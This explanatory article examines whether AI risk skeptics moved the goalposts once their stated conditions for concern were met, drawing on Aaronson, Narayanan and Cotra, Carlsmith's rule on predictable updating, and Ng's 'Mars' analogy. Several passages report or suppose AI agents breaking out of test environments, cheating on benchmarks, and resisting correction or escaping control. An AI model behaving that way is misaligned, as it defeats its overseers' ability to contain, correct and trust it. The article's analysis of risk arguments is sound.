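# AI risk skeptics' stated conditions for concern, and what happened when they were met

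## AI risk skeptics and the charge of moving the goalposts

AI risk skeptics think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or that the danger is too distant to work on now. Some have published stated conditions for concern, in which they name a task that AI would have to master, or an event that would have to happen, before worry made sense. AI systems have since done some of the things they named, and critics accuse the skeptics of moving the goalposts by replacing a criterion once AI has met it, without saying that the old one was wrong, or why.

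### What the skeptics doubt

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public argument is mostly about human extinction. Philosophers also count other outcomes as "existential", such as a permanent collapse of civilization. The paper distinguishes two ways AI might lead to extinction. People could cause it with AI, by accident or on purpose, for instance if an AI system helped a small group build a deadly pathogen. Or an AI system could itself pursue goals that conflict with human survival.

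The argument that an AI's own goals could make it dangerous has several steps. Specifying exactly what an AI should do is hard, so its goal is likely to differ somewhat from what its makers wanted. Whatever the goal is, staying switched on and acquiring resources will help the AI achieve it. A system that can improve its own design might then become far more capable than people in a short time. When its makers notice the mistake and try to correct it, the system resists, and by then it plans better than they do. A skeptic needs to reject only one of these steps to reject the argument, and skeptics differ on which one they reject.

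The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted stories of AI catastrophe in print since 2018. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) takes as his example "AI 2027", a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI seems safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people have become an obstacle. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributes the idea to the AI industry. The computer scientist Ben Recht objects to the forecasting. In *The Doom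 Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares today's warnings with the predictions of famine and collapse that Paul Ehrlich and the makers of the World3 computer model issued around 1970, also by extending exponential curves.

Nothing that an AI system does on a test bears directly on Ball's reason, and it bears only loosely on Recht's. Other objections do depend on the state of the technology. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is real, collected several dozen of them. The list in Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, includes the objection that superintelligent machines are too far off to bother about and the objection that no obvious path leads to them from current methods. Both can expire. Someone who holds them ought to be able to say what progress would make them expire, and most stated conditions come from people who argued in this way. (Yampolskiy's own definition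 of a skeptic is a loaded one. He describes skeptics as people who cast doubt on a scientific consensus, and likens the worst of them to deniers of climate change.)

How common the skeptical view is among researchers depends on what probability counts as "very unlikely". According to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, more than half of the 1,580 AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power (Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). A large minority could still have put the chance lower.

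People often use "skepticism" for two kinds of doubt about AI. Capability skepticism is doubt that AI, or a given kind of AI, will soon be able to do certain things. Risk skepticism is doubt that AI would cause a catastrophe even if it became very capable. The philosopher Dan Williams keeps the two separate. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts that AI has progressed fast, and has no patience with people who dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete or announce that the methods are about to fail. He doubts the narrower claim that AI will soon automate its own improvement, quickly surpass people at nearly every mental task, and remake the world shortly afterwards. Even there, he concedes that the best skeptical arguments challenge the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

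### The systems and the tests

Most of the recent argument is about language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and program. OpenAI's GPT series is the best known. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal.

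Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score can mislead if the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. It can also mislead if the benchmark is a poor proxy. Many benchmark tasks were chosen because success seemed to show a wider ability, such as understanding or common sense, that nobody can measure directly. Researchers may learn whether it does only after a machine has passed.

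Many predictions refer to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has no agreed definition. Swoboda and colleagues use the term for systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, as people do, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass human cognition. The term was more useful when AGI was further away. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when critics of AI may fairly change their criteria, quotes the writer Helen Toner, who observes that around 2006 people used "AGI" to distinguish it from programs that filtered spam or detected credit card fraud, and a vague term was good enough for that purpose. Current systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. A skeptic who promised to worry "when AGI is close" has therefore committed to very little, unless they defined AGI in the same text.

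### Aaronson's "shell game"

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist in Austin, Texas, made the accusation on 15 September 2026, a week after OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, an AI takeover in their lifetimes struck most of his circle of colleagues as science fiction. They found it absurd that a superintelligence could burst out of some hacker's basement with no warning. If a takeover were ever going to happen, they said, there would be signs. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium Problem. That would be the time to panic, and until then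 they didn't want to be bothered. Aaronson believes that even his most conservative colleagues would gladly have endorsed this.

That summer, AI agents had broken out of their test environments and a Millennium Problem had been solved. He writes that his present position is just the skeptical position of 2006 updated for these facts, and he expresses it as a scream, about three lines of the capital letter A. He asks anyone who finds this excessive to imagine sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years, and to consider whether their younger self would have taken it for the beginning of a "Singularity", the runaway acceleration of technology that futurists had predicted. His own answer is yes, and he doesn't allow it to be retracted.

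Aaronson recoils from a "shell game" in which AI does something dramatic and the skeptic replies that of course it can do that, that no one ever denied it, and that the time to rethink will come when AI does some further thing. The next year, AI does that too. Aaronson adds in brackets what he thinks the skeptic leaves out: that the skeptic did deny it, and won't rethink anything next time either.

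Aaronson also responds to a comparison skeptics favor, between fear of AI and apocalyptic religion. He fully accepts the resemblance, but tells a story about his evangelical neighbors in Texas, whose theology requires Jews to accept Christ after the Second Coming. He says he can hardly object to that, since he need only believe once it has happened. He argues that believing in the importance of AI now likewise requires only accepting what has already happened, because the evidence is front-page news and no longer just arguments and extrapolation.

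Aaronson says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of superintelligent AI, was right about what the greatest challenge of the age would be, and that he himself was wrong. He also says that enormous uncertainty remains about how things will go. He is saying that the conditions for taking the matter seriously have been met, without predicting catastrophe.

The essay names no skeptics and quotes nothing that any of them wrote in 2006, which is an obvious gap in its evidence against them. The person it describes playing a shell game is a composite, and a composite can easily be inconsistent even if no individual is. If one researcher said in 2006 that AI solving a Millennium Problem would alarm her, and another says in 2026 that it is no cause for alarm, computer scientists as a group look inconsistent even though neither researcher has changed position. Documents do support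 Aaronson's memory of the general mood. In 2009 the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field, and Yampolskiy reproduces its finding of "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The passage he reproduces contains nothing about what would have changed the panel's mind.

### The AI effect, and a defense of moving goalposts

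The complaint is much older than language models. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described how a problem stops counting as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it, which is called the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter had printed a one-line version in 1980, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

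The standard example is chess, which people had long regarded as a mark of intelligence. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics replied that it had won by brute force, searching vast numbers of positions without understanding any of them.

The critics were moving a goalpost, but they had also learned something. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to suppose that any machine able to beat a world chess champion would have to be clever in other ways too. That was no longer reasonable once Deep Blue had won, because it could do nothing but play chess. On this reading, the victory showed that chess was a poor test of broader intelligence, and it would have been foolish to keep relying on it for the sake of consistency.

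*Summits and Goalposts* generalizes the point by comparing it to a false summit, a ridge that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. One of its examples comes from a seminar discussion of friendship with chatbots. A student who had made friends online, entirely through text, realized only by comparison with chatbots that those friendships had always rested on the assumption that the friends would meet if one traveled to the other's town. This was a real criterion for friendship, though nobody had needed to state it before.

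Any evasion can be presented as a false summit, so the essay proposes a way to tell them apart, taken from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When the orbit of Uranus departed from Newton's predictions, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Ptolemy's followers, who believed that everything circled the Earth, accounted for each awkward observation by adding another small circle to their model. These additions predicted nothing new. A skeptic who revises a criterion well behaves like the Newtonians, by explaining why the old test failed and committing to a new one before the next results are in.

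This is a good standard, and outsiders can check it against dated texts, but it has two limits when the subject is catastrophe. First, the chess defense works best for machines that do one thing. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, notes that the AI models best at translation also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either, so it is harder to dismiss one of their successes as a narrow trick. Second, the false-summit argument concerns what intelligence or understanding really is, while danger depends on what a system does. An agent can break into a company's servers whether or not it understands anything.

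### Four questions for each case

A charge of moving the goalposts has to attach to a particular person and a particular sentence. Four questions settle whether it does:

1. What exactly did the person say, and when?
2. Was it a condition for concern, or only a claim about what AI could do?
3. Has it been met, partly met or not met, or is it impossible to test?
4. Did the author then change their view, change the criterion and give a reason, change it without giving one, or say nothing that anyone can find?

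The distinction between a condition and a capability claim is the one that gets lost most often. In the open letter Alexander accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress in 2019, again in 2022 and again in 2023. The 2022 episode began when the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds one more. Alexander expected later models to manage it, Pinker guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 did. That is a failed prediction about capability. It would be a moved goalpost only if Pinker had said that a model able to count trophies would make him worry, and Alexander does not claim that he did. Pinker's case against catastrophe rests on a view of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others, and all of them limited by what only observation and experiment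 can teach. Alexander thinks that the failed predictions grew out of this same view and so count against it. He may well be right, and then Pinker has a weaker argument than he had in 2019. But a weaker argument is a different fault from a broken commitment. (Williams, for his part, counts Pinker among the responsible skeptics who accept what AI can do.)

It can be just as hard to say whether a condition has been met, even for the conditions in Aaronson's essay. The mathematical one clearly has been, and by late November, as Williams reports, a mathematician working with the AI model Claude had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem. But the condition about agents, as Aaronson remembered it, had two parts, that they would escape and that they would do so in pursuit of strange goals of their own. On 7 August 2026, five weeks before the essay, Aaronson wrote that the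 escaped agents had so far "merely" been trying to cheat on benchmarks that people had set them. By his own account, then, the condition was partly met. A skeptic from 2006 could point this out in 2026 without moving the goalposts, though it would be little reason for reassurance.

A skeptic's silence after their condition has been met is the hardest outcome to interpret. Most people who make a passing remark about the future never return to it, and a skeptic who hasn't retracted a claim may be stubborn, may have privately changed their mind, or may just not have been asked.

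## What a stated condition commits a skeptic to

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A skeptic who says "there is no need to worry before AI can do X" makes X a necessary condition for worry. One who says "if AI does X, I will worry" makes X a sufficient condition. The first statement does not entail the second. For example, a skeptic might hold that no AI can threaten people until it can carry out plans lasting months, but remain calm after an AI does so because they think it would also need money, access to machinery and some reason to do harm.

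Strictly, "not until X" means only that X is necessary, but in ordinary speech it usually also implies that X is enough. A parent who says "no ice cream until you've eaten your peas" hasn't strictly promised ice cream, but a child who eats the peas and gets none has a fair complaint. Readers understand a skeptic's "not until" the same way, so skeptics who mean only that X is necessary can avoid confusion by saying what else they are waiting for. Aaronson remembers his colleagues saying when it would be time to panic and refusing to worry any earlier, which made their condition both necessary and sufficient.

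Even if a skeptic says only that X is necessary for a catastrophe, they should raise their estimate of the risk when X happens. If a catastrophe cannot happen without X, its probability is the probability of X multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given X. Once X happens, its probability becomes 1, so the skeptic has to divide their old estimate by the probability they had assigned to X. The estimate rises a hundredfold for a skeptic who gave X one chance in a hundred, and hardly at all for one who was almost certain of X. "I only said it was necessary" is therefore a good reason to keep the old estimate only if the skeptic already expected X.

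### Carlsmith's limit on changes of mind

People who state a condition for concern are predicting how their own opinion will change, and probability theory restricts such predictions, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that he and many others became much more worried when they tried a new AI model, although he had expected models to improve about that fast.

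A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. Their credence today should equal the average of the credences they might have later, each weighted by how likely they think they are to have it. Carlsmith imagines a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. So today they should put the chance at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

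A person who ignores the rule can lose money by their own standards. Suppose the same person wrongly predicts that a scary-smart model would take them only to 20%. A ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe would then be worth $20 to them, so they agree now to sell one for $30 if the model turns out scary smart. It does, their fear jumps to 50%, and they must hand over for $30 a ticket that they now value at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

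It follows that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. In general, the chance they give to a rise to x times the present figure can be at most 1/x. If that chance were larger, the average of their possible future credences would be above the present figure even if their credence fell to zero, the lowest it can go, in every other case.

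A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and says that X would raise it to 5% must think X is at most 2% likely, since 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If they think X is exactly 2% likely, they must also be certain that there will be no catastrophe without X. If they think X is 30% likely, their credence in catastrophe would have to be at least 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, before X happened, which is fifteen times the figure they gave.

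A stated condition implies a forecast, whether or not the skeptic intended one. Someone who is almost sure there is no danger, and who says X would alarm them, implies that X is very unlikely. If X then happens and they reply that everyone saw it coming, they were wrong about at least one of three things: how sure they were that there was no danger, how likely X was, or how much X would alarm them.

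The same reasoning applies to conditions about other people's opinions. Carlsmith considers someone who puts the danger below 0.1% and is waiting for a peer-reviewed paper in a journal like *Nature*. If they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%. Someone who stayed below 1% "until the experts worry" should likewise have considered how likely the experts were to start worrying.

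The limit is most severe for very small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. By Carlsmith's arithmetic, a person with that credence can assign at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. If they also thought AI would more likely than not improve as fast as it has, seeing that progress could at most double their estimate.

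Carlsmith is cautious about holding skeptics to their stated probabilities. Thorstad later called his own number "too generous" and doubted that estimating the risk made methodological sense, and a person who rejects such estimates can hardly be held to one. Carlsmith also imagines someone badgered into stating the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then one in 10<sup>40</sup>, and the questioner points out that they have raised it ten-billion-fold in a second. The questioner has learned nothing about the actual chance. People don't have a complete set of probabilities for every opinion they might later hold, and someone who gives a very small number may mean only that they don't believe the claim.

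The rule does allow skeptics to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace, imagines a passenger on a river boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign after one mile saying so. The passenger should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and become more worried, but their credence in dying should then rise only to 10%. If it jumps to 50%, either they have learned something else or their initial estimate was wrong.

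Some skeptics can also say in good faith, "X would frighten me, but it shouldn't." A person with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to adopt that estimate beforehand. The limit applies only to people who trust their later judgment. Skeptics who publish a condition normally imply that they do, since there is little point in telling readers what would make them irrational.

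When an old estimate turns out to be badly wrong, Carlsmith thinks the best response is to say "oops" and move to the right number at once. He did this himself when he more than doubled his 2021 estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, soon after making it. Keeping a present estimate low to match a past one would make the error worse. He applies the same limit to people who are nearly certain of doom. If they are at 99.99%, they should think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

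### Doubting the machine or doubting the danger

Carlsmith found his mistake by breaking his 5% risk estimate into parts. He had given a 65% chance that advanced AI agents would be developed by 2070, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if they were. He tried to imagine facing billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and feeling 92% sure that humanity would be all right. He expected to be much more scared than that.

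The same division separates skeptics whose overall estimates look alike:

- One skeptic gives powerful AI a 1% chance and thinks that, if it came, catastrophe would have a 10% chance. The product is 0.1%.
- Another gives powerful AI a 90% chance and catastrophe a 0.13% chance if it comes. The product is about 0.12%, and both that figure and the 90% are medians from a study of skeptical forecasters.

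When powerful AI arrives, the first skeptic's estimate jumps to 10%, while the second's moves only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The first was a capability skeptic, whose low estimate depended almost entirely on powerful AI not existing. The second was a risk skeptic who already expected powerful AI, so a critic who demands that they panic when it arrives has misunderstood their position. They should change their estimate in response to evidence about the other factor, how dangerous powerful AI is once it exists. Examples would be evidence that powerful systems resist correction, or that the people in charge of them keep losing control.

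The second skeptic's indifference depends on powerful AI arriving roughly when they expected. If they had spread their 90% probability over the rest of the century and powerful AI came within five years, engineers and governments would have had decades less to prepare, and their 0.13% estimate might no longer be right.

The two kinds of doubt can occur in any combination. Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who looks for where AI systems break, has both. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, he calls the evidence that these systems are heading toward AGI "flimsy". He thinks the greatest danger comes from believing in AGI, because believers trust brittle systems with work the systems cannot do. Gary Marcus shares much of the doubt about capability but has long been alarmed. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed safety reviews before wide release, much as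 new drugs do. He reasons that unreliable machines can do great harm if people rely on them or misuse them.

The "AI 2027" forecasters don't share the skeptics' doubts about how soon strong AGI will arrive or how hard it will be to control. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk magazine in November 2025, three of them give 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for what they call strong AGI. They expect most ways of controlling AI to fail as systems become superhuman, unless someone has first solved the problem of giving those systems the right goals.

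Critics most often overlook the combination of expecting rapid progress and doubting that it will end in disaster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) come close to this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three computer scientists expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they argue that people and organizations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. The quadrant in their title comes from a different chart, which plots how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks in the way. They do not deny that AI carries serious risk, and they want a broad set of defenses, of which they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

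| | Doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe | Takes the danger seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI will soon be very capable | Salvaggio. A large, reliable advance in ability would count against him. | Gary Marcus. An advance would change what he worries about more than whether he worries. |
| Expects rapid gains in ability | Kapoor and colleagues, with the reservations above. AI gaining authority faster than institutions can adapt would count against them. | The "AI 2027" forecasters. A long stall, or proof that people can control very capable systems, would count against them. |

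Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not fit neatly into any cell, because he doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence but expects other methods to do so safely.

### The conditions Narayanan has published

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't use the word to mean minor.

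Narayanan and Kapoor's view adds a step to the two-part calculation above. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. People would therefore have to test even a very capable system, buy it, get it past regulators and change their habits before it could do much. They expect this to remain true if AI begins to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

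They also call this a very weak claim, one that many readers find almost tautological. If the thesis is only that effects follow deployment, no advance in AI could refute it. The claim about speed can be tested, and Narayanan has been unusually willing to say what would change his mind about it.

He did so in April 2025 with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who fears that AI companies could reach superintelligence with little warning. In Cotra and Narayanan's conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, she proposed several developments and asked how he would react to each:

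- *A personal assistant.* If a fairly general assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he wanted to use it, his evaluation would change significantly.
- *A reliable but uneconomic agent.* If a small team built an agent that could shop or plan a wedding dependably, he would find it "super convincing" even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.
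- *Deference inside AI companies.* If staff were rapidly handing AI systems broad authority, including a team leader's responsibilities, procurement and control of large sums, that would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

He added that if attackers gained on defenders in computer security as AI improved, he would be convinced that people should consider slowing down at some level of capability.

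All of these conditions concern reliability, authority or the balance between attack and defense. None is a test score, as one would expect from people whose doubt is about deployment. Narayanan did not offer escape as a condition either. When Cotra raised an AI's ability to survive on its own, he said people should assume every model will be capable of escaping and copying itself, and should not let safety depend on this being hard. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments may have embarrassed Aaronson's colleagues, but they met none of the conditions Narayanan set in this conversation.

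The condition about deference is at most partly met. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's statement that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, and an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had made two years' progress in one at the earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI's figures are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that its agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks in one area. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work.

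Writing most of a company's code is a lot of work, but it is not the same as having the authority over teams, purchases and large sums of money that Cotra described. Outsiders also cannot see enough to tell whether the condition has been met. Cotra had asked Narayanan to imagine a "crystal ball" into the companies, but Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

The assistant is also awkward to judge because Narayanan made his own wish to use it part of the test. Its failure to appear would be weak evidence, since both he and the "AI 2027" forecasters say in the Asterisk essay that they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Only the assistant's early arrival would help decide between their views.

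The same essay sets a much larger condition, the arrival of strong AGI, which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top human experts, and do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys such a system within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They have also written that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI automates AI research. They could consistently expect the thesis to survive self-improvement, but with less confidence.

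The concession about strong AGI is clear and substantial, but it would come only when such a system was already in use, too late to prepare for it. The conditions Narayanan gave Cotra are more useful because they could be met while there was still time to act. He assumes that such warnings will come, and thinks that if they don't, the most likely reason will be that people failed to measure the right things. Cotra worries that the important changes would happen first inside companies, where few people could measure them.

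### When a skeptic may change the criterion

Psychologists have long dealt with a version of this problem. They cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they need reasons to think that a test measures the intended trait, a property called construct validity. In the 1955 paper that established the idea, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that psychologists should trust a test when its scores fit a wider theory of the trait. If people who score high for anxiety behave no more anxiously than anyone else, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety may be mistaken, or the study may have been badly run.

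A skeptic whose condition has been met can explain the result in three ways, and each commits them to something different. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, the study was bad, and the remedy is to repeat the test with new questions and the same pass mark. If the machine found a shortcut, the test was bad, and the skeptic may replace it after showing what the shortcut was. If the machine passed fairly and still lacks the wider ability, the skeptic's theory about what the task requires was wrong. This is a bigger concession, because that theory was often their reason for being calm. According to *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), researchers disagree about what intelligence and generality are. When a condition depends on a disputed trait like these, a skeptic can blame the test forever unless they say what they mean by the word.

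The standard that *Summits and Goalposts* borrows from Lakatos, explaining why the old test failed and committing to a new one in advance, therefore needs an addition. A reader should also have been able to foresee the new test from the skeptic's earlier statements. This requirement matters most, because almost any test looks flawed to someone who dislikes the result. It also fits Carlsmith's rule. A skeptic who already suspects that a machine could pass by a trick can state in the condition that X would move them to 5% only if the machine managed it on fresh problems. If they add the exception afterwards, nobody can tell whether they had it in mind before.

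Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of benchmarks largely meets this standard. In the 2025 Asterisk essay, they agreed with their opponents that AI might saturate nearly all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, outscoring the best human experts. They said in advance that this would not show that AI could do the corresponding jobs, because the benchmarks had "poor construct validity". The "AI 2027" forecasters thought the gap between benchmark scores and job performance was real but smaller, and regarded some tests of AI research as important evidence.

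In 2026 both men helped run a new kind of test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that earlier evaluations mostly tested whether an agent could improve a fixed score. A researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and recognize when to start again. They gave an AI agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. Those papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

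The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the faults during the work, but the agent responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and it never started over. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. A second model from a different company, tried on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways.

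Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. The study also discloses that some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But evidence from another group supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had just invented. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

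The new criterion's authors gave a reason for it, and they had objected to the old one before AI met it. It is less clear what they would be committed to if AI met the new one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI might greatly speed up AI research without being able to do all of it, so the acceleration that worries Cotra may not require success at open-ended research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence that such a speedup has already begun.

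A long series of revisions deserves more suspicion than any one of them. A skeptic who explains that a test was flawed also admits that they chose it badly, or trusted someone else who did. After three or four such explanations, they may still be right about the latest test, but they have good reason to doubt their ability to recognize a warning in advance, and should take less reassurance from the next test.

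## Andrew Ng's Mars analogy and estimates of how far off advanced AI is

Narayanan's conditions are things AI would have to do. An older argument for calm, based only on timing, is that AI might become dangerous eventually, but so far in the future that nobody can usefully prepare now. Its best-known advocate is Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera.

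### "Overpopulation on the planet Mars"

In February 2015, a reporter asked Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, about fears that AI might wipe out humanity. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he made no effort to keep AI from going bad for the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In hundreds of years, he said, people might have colonized Mars and be dying of pollution there, but working on that now would not be productive. He said some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", and that he did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

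The reporter also asked whether AI might be sentient in 40 years. Ng gave no date, but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. For example, translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, but still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

Ng repeated the comparison for at least two years. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he applied it to "killer robots" at a conference in March 2016. He accepted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and he did not object to other people forming committees on the question, though he didn't want to sit on one. He was less tolerant in a written answer from the same year, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, where he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence",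 added "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!", and complained that such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom. In a March 2017 talk at Stanford, he applied it to "evil AI killer robots" and again said that sentient AI was hundreds or thousands of years away, if it ever came (Lynch, 2017).

The words "evil" and "sentient" make the fear sound sillier than it is, because the usual argument for concern requires only a capable system with a slightly wrong goal.

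### What the comparison implies

Ng's comparison was meant to show that dangerous AI is centuries away and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. These claims imply that the work would become reasonable once the danger is near, or once it turns out that preparing will take about as long as the time remaining. Ng never said how near the danger would have to be. His line about landing on Mars suggests a milestone well before overpopulation, but he did not say which achievement in AI would count as landing.

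Readers disagreed at the time about how much Ng had claimed. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum discussion about unfriendly AI (UFAI), one participant defended him, arguing that he had said only that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, and that this seemed accurate. Another pointed out that Ng had compared it to a problem that would be absurd to work on today, which made the worry itself look ridiculous.

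Ng's 2016 answer also weakens the claim about centuries. He explained that AI was still very limited because almost all its value came from learning on labeled data, which is scarce. Everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabeled data, he wrote, but nobody could predict when it would come. If so, nobody could know that it was centuries off. Language models, which learn mostly from unlabeled text, became the leading technology within a few years.

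### The dates that researchers gave

Surveys of AI researchers are one check on "hundreds of years", and *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject, used one to answer Ng. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, before Ng spoke. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

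That sample was weak. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who go to such conferences probably expect AGI sooner than most of their colleagues do.

Later surveys questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the 2023 survey also included researchers who had published in a leading journal. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was answered in 2016 by 352 people, 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers to the same questions in 2022 and 2023. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was when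 machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey year | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which the estimated date for machines that can do every or almost every human task was 2060.

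The last column is the best support for Ng. In 2016, while he was repeating the comparison, researchers who were asked about occupations estimated that full automation was 120 years away. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap of about 70 years between the task and occupation estimates, but suspect that the wording of the questions caused at least part of it. Even the latest date in the table is less than 150 years after the survey that produced it, well short of Ng's "hundreds".

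The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the new ones gave similar answers, so the change in sample does not explain the shift. It is still hard to know how much weight to give the shift, because the forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular skill.

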